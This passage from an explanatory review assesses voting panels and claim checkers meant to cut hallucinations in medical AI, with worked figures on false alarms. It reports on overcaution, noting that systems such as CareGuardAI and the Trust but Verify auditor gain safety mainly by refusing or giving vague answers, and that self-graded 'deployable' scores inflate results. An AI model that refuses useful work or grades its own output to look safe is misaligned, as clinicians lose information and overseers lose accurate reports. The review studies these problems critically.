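Wu and colleagues scored only what the systems recommended, whereas Jang and colleagues looked for hallucinations only in the explanations, so their results don't contradict each other. A guardian that adds a forgotten test makes the advice safer, even if the explanation contains as many false claims as before.

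### Seven votes and no hallucinations?

A study from Binghamton University reported a hallucination rate of zero for a system of seven models. The models read a patient's symptoms described in everyday language, consult medical databases and vote, according to ICT&Health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* (2026).

*Protocol for evaluating ChatGPT in biomedical association generation and verification* (Hamed and Rocha, 2026) used seven small open models to match 10,000 symptom terms to entries in a standard list of symptoms. ChatGPT had generated the terms; they were not patients' descriptions. In earlier work, only 40% to 64% of such terms had matched an entry exactly, because ChatGPT tends to write "puffy face" where the list has "facial edema". For each term, software retrieved the 30 entries closest in meaning. Each model then picked the best one, and the entry with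 the most votes won.

At least four models agreed on 76.85% of the terms, and two or three agreed on the rest. "No hallucinations" means that every term received an entry from the list. This was nearly guaranteed because the models were choosing from real entries, and it doesn't show that the entries were right.

Hamed and Rocha list 20 of the matches that won with only two or three votes, and describe them as correct. Several are reasonable, such as "bronchopulmonary bleeding" for "pulmonary hemorrhage". But the system also matched "copper glycosylation deficit" to "memory impairment", and it assigned "copper-coloredwillappearinjson" to "darkening of skin", although that input is plainly a formatting accident that a check on hallucinations should have rejected.

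The method may still be useful for tidying vocabulary, and the terms with four or more votes are probably matched better than these 20. The published results don't include the accuracy of any of the seven models alone, so they can't show whether voting helped.

### Different models, or just more of them?

Copies of one model share its gaps in knowledge, so a team of different models should have fewer errors in common. The NOHARM study tested this with teams of three, which kept the number of calls the same. It gave three copies of one model a diversity score of 1, and three models from three companies a score of 3. Each extra point of diversity was associated with about 5 more points of safety.

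The aggregator swap suggests another explanation for that pattern. When Jang and colleagues mixed a weak model with a strong one, the result was about as good as the strong model alone. If this is typical, a mixed team will beat the average of its members simply because it is more likely to include a good one. Comparing the team with its best member is a stricter test.

*Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models from many developers on 169 multiple-choice radiology questions. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with a report that a retrieval system had compiled for that question. All 34 models received the same report.

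| | From memory | With the shared report |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Typical (median) share of models behind the most popular answer | 85% | 97% |
| Most popular answer was right | 153 of 169 | 149 of 169 |
| Best single model | 148 of 169 | 154 of 169 |

When the models answered from memory, the vote of all 34 beat the best single model by five questions. Voting also spares a hospital from having to know in advance which model will do best. But if 34 models with an accuracy of 74% had made independent errors, the vote would have been wrong on fewer than one of the 169 questions. It was wrong on 16, so models from different developers also share many of their errors.

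The shared report made the average model better but the vote slightly worse. The difference of four questions could be chance, but a likely mechanism is that a report pointing to the wrong answer misleads many models at once. On 11 questions, the models agreed more strongly than before on a wrong answer, and in the worst case the share of models with the right answer fell by 79 percentage points. Farajiamiri and colleagues conclude that agreement is an imperfect sign of correctness. It is probably a weaker sign when every agent reads the same retrieved passages than when models answer independently.

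A team of models also uses more computing power than one model, which might explain some of its gains. A single model can use the same power by reasoning for longer, or by answering several times and choosing its most common answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), Tran and Kiela allowed single models and teams the same number of thinking tokens, and the single models did better on multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts. According to Jang and colleagues, one model that answers repeatedly achieves much of the improvement that earlier studies credited to debate.

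Jang and colleagues compared a single model call with systems that sometimes made seven or more, and the NOHARM team compared one call with two or three. The extra computing could therefore account for some of the higher task scores and some of the safety gain. It can't explain why hallucinations increased for three of the four models, since those systems did worse despite the extra computing.

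## Can a separate checker catch what the first model invents?

A separate checker can catch most unsupported claims if it has good evidence to compare them with, but the checkers tested so far also reject many sound claims. In the most informative test on a system's own errors, a checker blocked 138 of the 139 claims it should have blocked, but also 67 of the 222 it should have allowed. Some of the most impressive results come from systems that became safer mainly by answering less, or from tests in which a system graded itself.

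A checker, or verifier, compares each claim with a patient's record, a guideline or a drug database, whereas the agents in a panel or debate read one another's opinions. If every copy of a model has learned the wrong dose, a debate among the copies is unlikely to reveal the error, but checking the hospital's drug list can. Developers call both designs "multi-agent", so a buyer can't tell from the label whether a system checks any evidence.

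### From draft to corrected text

Like VeriFact, a verifier splits the draft into claims, looks for evidence on each one and labels it. It then acts on the labels. In the clinic letter with the mistaken "methotrexate 15 mg once daily", it can delete "once daily", change it to "once weekly", block the letter, or highlight the phrase for the doctor.

Each of these options has a drawback. Deleting "once daily" removes a dangerous error but leaves the letter without a dosing frequency. Rewriting it works only if the record contains the correct frequency. A refusal also withholds the correct parts of the letter. A warning keeps the whole letter but takes up the doctor's time.

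The earlier steps can also fail. Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, measured how well their software splits a medical AI agent's answers into claims. It recovered 93.5% of the claims on a reference list. But when a claim contained numbers, dates or similar values, which are critical in a prescription, the software preserved them exactly only 56% of the time.

The search may find a passage that supports a false claim. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) gives the example of a claim that aspirin is safe for children with viral infections. A badly chosen passage could support this claim, even though aspirin can give these children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. The system therefore also checks claims against a knowledge graph, a database that stores medical facts as links between drugs, diseases and other items.

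Some checkers control when they search, as in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026). One of the methods it tests, W2T, lost points because it more often requested a search beyond the limit of four instead of returning an answer.

### What deletion costs

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported. A checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims, wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and deletes everything it flags. The rate of unsupported claims falls from 5% to 1.2% (10 of the remaining 865), but the checker deletes 95 sound claims along with 40 unsupported ones.

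The table shows what happens if the checker still catches 80% of the unsupported claims but has a different false alarm rate.

| Sound claims wrongly flagged | Unsupported claims after deletion | Sound claims lost | Share of flags that are false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1% | 19 | 32% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 95 | 70% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 285 | 88% |

The rate of unsupported claims is nearly the same in all three rows, but the number of sound claims lost rises fifteenfold. If a study reports only the hallucination rate before and after checking, readers can't tell a careful checker from one that deletes nearly a third of the sound claims.

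If the checker flags claims instead of deleting them, no correct claims are lost, but the doctor has to review 135 flags to find 40 errors. A note with 30 claims would have about four flags, three of them false. A doctor who learns that most flags are false may start to ignore them.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, measured this trade-off on errors that models had made themselves. They used the model's attention, the weight it gives each part of its input as it writes, rather than a separate checker. They scored a sentence as poorly grounded if its attention was spread thinly over the source. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, judged whether the source fully supported each sentence.

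They tested HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a small medical model, on summaries of consultations and radiology reports. The source fully supported 61.7% of the model's sentences. Withholding the 20% with the lowest scores raised that share to 72.6%. Per 1,000 sentences, this removes about 164 that lack full support and 36 that have it, a far better ratio than in the example above, partly because the model made so many errors. About 219 sentences without full support would remain. Withholding 60% raised the supported share to 80.4% but removed nearly half of the supported sentences.

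The method worked much less well for Qwen3-8B, a general model, raising its supported share only from 62% to about 65%. Yan and colleagues suggest highlighting the doubtful sentences for a doctor, which would avoid the loss.

### Fewer errors through refusal

Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, built a system to stop models from recommending drugs that regulators have banned. They wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the most plausible answer is a drug that is now banned or withdrawn, or that carries a black box warning, the strongest warning on a US drug label. One is rofecoxib, an arthritis painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks.

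The system uses the same model in five roles. One separates medical questions from small talk, and another handles the small talk. For a medical question, a clinical role picks an option, an extractor names the drug and the condition, and an auditor searches the web for bans and safety alerts. If the auditor rejects the drug, the clinical role tries again without it, up to three times. If it finds no safe option, the system makes no recommendation.

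The table gives averages over five open models. The last row follows from the published scores.

| | Single model call | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a drug (counted as an error) | 96% | 38% |
| Chose the banned or warned-about drug | 86% | 30% |
| Made no recommendation | 4% | 62% |

The error rate fell by 58 percentage points. Osama and colleagues describe the reduction as about 53%, which matches only the smallest percentage-point drop among the five models.

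Almost all of the improvement came from refusals, and a program that refused every question would have had a perfect score. None of the questions had a safe drug as its best answer, so the test can't show how often the auditor would reject a good treatment. It could do so often if it treats a black box warning as a ban, because many drugs with such warnings, including methotrexate, are still in ordinary use.

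The models made these errors themselves, but on questions designed to provoke errors. The test also favoured the auditor because, according to the paper, the questions came from DrugBank, a drug database that the auditor also consults. The system still chose the problem drug on 30% of questions. Technical failures may explain part of this, because 14% to 26% of calls to the agents didn't produce a usable result.

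The researchers also tried a few questions on commercial chatbots that can search the web. GPT-5.3 stated that a drug was no longer on the market but recommended it anyway. The exam-style wording may have led it to pick the intended answer, and there were too few trials to estimate a rate. Still, the example shows that finding the right fact is not enough if nothing forces the model to use it.

### Planted errors and natural ones

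Researchers often test checkers on errors they have planted, so that they know where the errors are. Ye, He and colleagues (2026) did this in *CuraView* with discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. They had a language model alter some of the sentences, for example by changing aspirin 81 mg to 325 mg or "no diabetes history" to "diabetes history".

One checker turns a patient's record into a graph that links diagnoses, drugs and test results. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and grades the sentence on a four-step scale from strong support to contradiction. In one comparison, building the graph with instructions to merge duplicate entries and group related laboratory tests raised the F1 score for detection from 0.55 to 0.79.

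On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, the best version of the checker found 90.9% of the planted contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were right. Before training on planted errors from other patients, the same model found only 43%. The answer key was the log of planted changes, so the checker was trained and tested on the same kind of error. A manual review of a sample matched the key about 97% of the time, which suggests that the labels were mostly right, but not that real errors resemble planted ones.

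Planting many errors also makes the checker's flags look more reliable. The checker found 83.5% of all planted errors, and 81.2% of its flags were correct. If 40% of the sentences had been altered, which is the system's default, it must have flagged about 13% of the unaltered sentences. In a summary with errors in only 5% of its sentences, the same checker's flags would be correct about a quarter of the time.

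Ye and colleagues also ran the checker on unaltered summaries that Meditron-7B, a medical model, had written for 25 patients. The checker flagged 45 of 154 sentences. It classified 38 of the 45 as invented facts, the type it had identified worst in the test with planted errors (F1 score of 0.11). No doctor reviewed the flags, so it is unknown how many were right. In the main test, one false alarm concerned a patient who had received fluids through a drip, which the discharge instructions implied but the structured record did not list separately.

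CuraView only flags sentences, so it removes nothing from the summary. It doesn't look for omissions either.

*ProvenanceGuard* provides a better test on natural errors. Alvarez and colleagues at Multiverse Computing used 281 logs of a medical AI agent that looked up patient records and research papers. Their checker tests whether a claim is supported and whether the support comes from the source cited. Suppose the agent writes, "According to the patient's chart, empagliflozin reduced a mortality endpoint." If a trial abstract supports the finding but the chart doesn't, a checker that pools all the documents would still pass the sentence.

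For each claim, the system picks the most likely source, and a small language model judges whether that source implies the claim. Another program combines this judgement with other signals, such as missing numbers, and decides whether to block the claim. The researchers tested the system on 361 claims from 40 answers. A different model had labelled the claims, and human experts had reviewed the labels.

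| | Claims that deserved blocking | Sound claims |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 138 | 67 |
| Passed | 1 | 155 |

Deleting every blocked claim would cut the share of unsupported claims from 39% to under 1%, but would also remove 30% of the sound ones. The researchers chose this strict setting, and a looser one would remove fewer sound claims. This is the most independent of the tests described here because the labels came from neither the checker nor the agent, but its sample of 40 answers is small. MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores where a claim came from, was about as good at blocking, with an F1 score of 0.78 compared with 0.80.

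The agent's logs were a poor test of whether the checker can spot a wrong source, because none of them mixed patient records with research papers. Alvarez and colleagues therefore planted 50 wrong attributions, each with a single explicit swap, and the checker caught all 50. On a harder set of questions with many similar documents, the system picked the right source for half of the claims. That fell to 39% when the documents included a chart on the same topic from the wrong patient. A fact from the wrong chart is as dangerous as evidence about the wrong drug, which Caruzzo and colleagues found in otherwise faithful answers.

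### Who checks the checker?

ProvenanceGuard blocks a whole answer if any claim in it fails, and it blocked 173 of the 281 answers. A repair step revised these, and all 173 passed a second check. That is weak evidence of the answers' quality, because the same checker judged the repairs. In 144 of the 173, the software had replaced the remaining unverified content with a cautious response that made no factual claims. Such a response is very unlikely to fail a check on claims, but it may leave the doctor's question unanswered.

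*CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It describes a system that answers patients' questions. A small model sorts each question by risk, asks about missing details such as pregnancy, and gives safety instructions to GPT-4o-mini, which writes the answer. Two checkers, both using a small Llama model, then score the answer from 1 to 5, one for clinical risk and one for hallucination. The system releases the answer if both scores are 2 or lower. Otherwise it rewrites the answer up to three times and blocks it if it still fails.

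The paper doesn't describe the hallucination checker looking anything up. The checker seems to rely on what it learned in training, which makes it closer to a second opinion than to a check against evidence. The researchers tested it on 200 items from MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs true answers with deliberately false ones. Its AUROC was 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, and it was less sensitive to false statements that sounded plausible.

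In the full system, 98.7% to 99.8% of answers were "deployable", depending on the benchmark, compared with 60% to 87% for GPT-4o-mini alone. But "deployable" means the system's own checkers gave the answer low scores, so any error they miss counts as a success.

The checkers also contributed little to the improvement, because they sent back at most about 1% of the drafts. Most of the gain must have come from the controller's instructions. But the researchers report that when they removed the hallucination checker, 42% of answers to the MedHallu questions had a high hallucination score. This is hard to reconcile with the full system, where almost every first draft passed.

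The instructions seem to have made the answers vaguer. When a woman six months pregnant asked whether she could take aspirin, GPT-4o-mini advised her to consult her healthcare provider. It added that doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and that regular or high doses are usually inadvisable. Nasarian and colleagues classify this as prescribing medication. CareGuardAI's answer also refers her to a doctor, but says only that aspirin is "sometimes used in specific circumstances" and can pose risks. The researchers acknowledge that the system may refer low-risk questions to doctors too often, but they didn't measure how much useful information the answers lost.

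Companies that sell clinical software make similar claims. Abridge sells an ambient scribe that more than 150 health systems use, according to HLTH (2025). Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a checker that reviews each draft note before the doctor sees it. A model trained on more than 50,000 examples looks for confabulations, by which the company means unsupported claims in general. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In the company's example, a patient says he takes Prozac and then corrects himself to Lexapro, and the system changes the drug in the note.

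Abridge reports that its checker caught 97% of confabulations on an internal benchmark, while GPT-4o caught 82%. The benchmark covers more than 10,000 realistic encounters and includes claims altered to make them unsupported. The company gives no false alarm rate, which matters because a checker that flagged every claim would catch 100% of confabulations. It also doesn't report how many errors remain in finished notes.

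The white paper cites no outside test of the 97% figure. Abridge says elsewhere that it gives technical support to partner health systems that run independent studies of its products. Such a study would need to compare the recordings with the notes as they stood before and after the automatic corrections. Doctors review every note, but only after the checker has changed it, so they might not notice that a true statement is missing.

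### What does a useful checker need?

A checker needs evidence that doesn't depend on the first model's memory, such as the patient's record or a current drug database. It can run on the same model as the writer, as the auditor in *Trust but Verify* does, but it shares that model's weaknesses in reading the evidence. The evidence also has to be about the right patient and drug, and even a source-aware checker often gets this wrong when several documents look alike.

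A checker needs a low false alarm rate, and the better the first model is, the lower that rate has to be. Suppose a checker catches 80% of unsupported claims, and a hospital wants at least half of its flags to be right. If 5% of the claims are unsupported, the checker can wrongly flag at most 4.2% of the sound ones. If only 1.5% are unsupported, the limit is 1.2%. ProvenanceGuard's false alarm rate of 30% is far above both limits, although its strict setting may suit an agent that gets more than a third of its claims wrong.

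A system that rewrites its own errors also needs a first model that can use corrections. In Jang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4-mini used them fairly well, but Llama-3.2-3B didn't. Showing the flags to a doctor would be safer than asking a model like Llama-3.2-3B for another draft.
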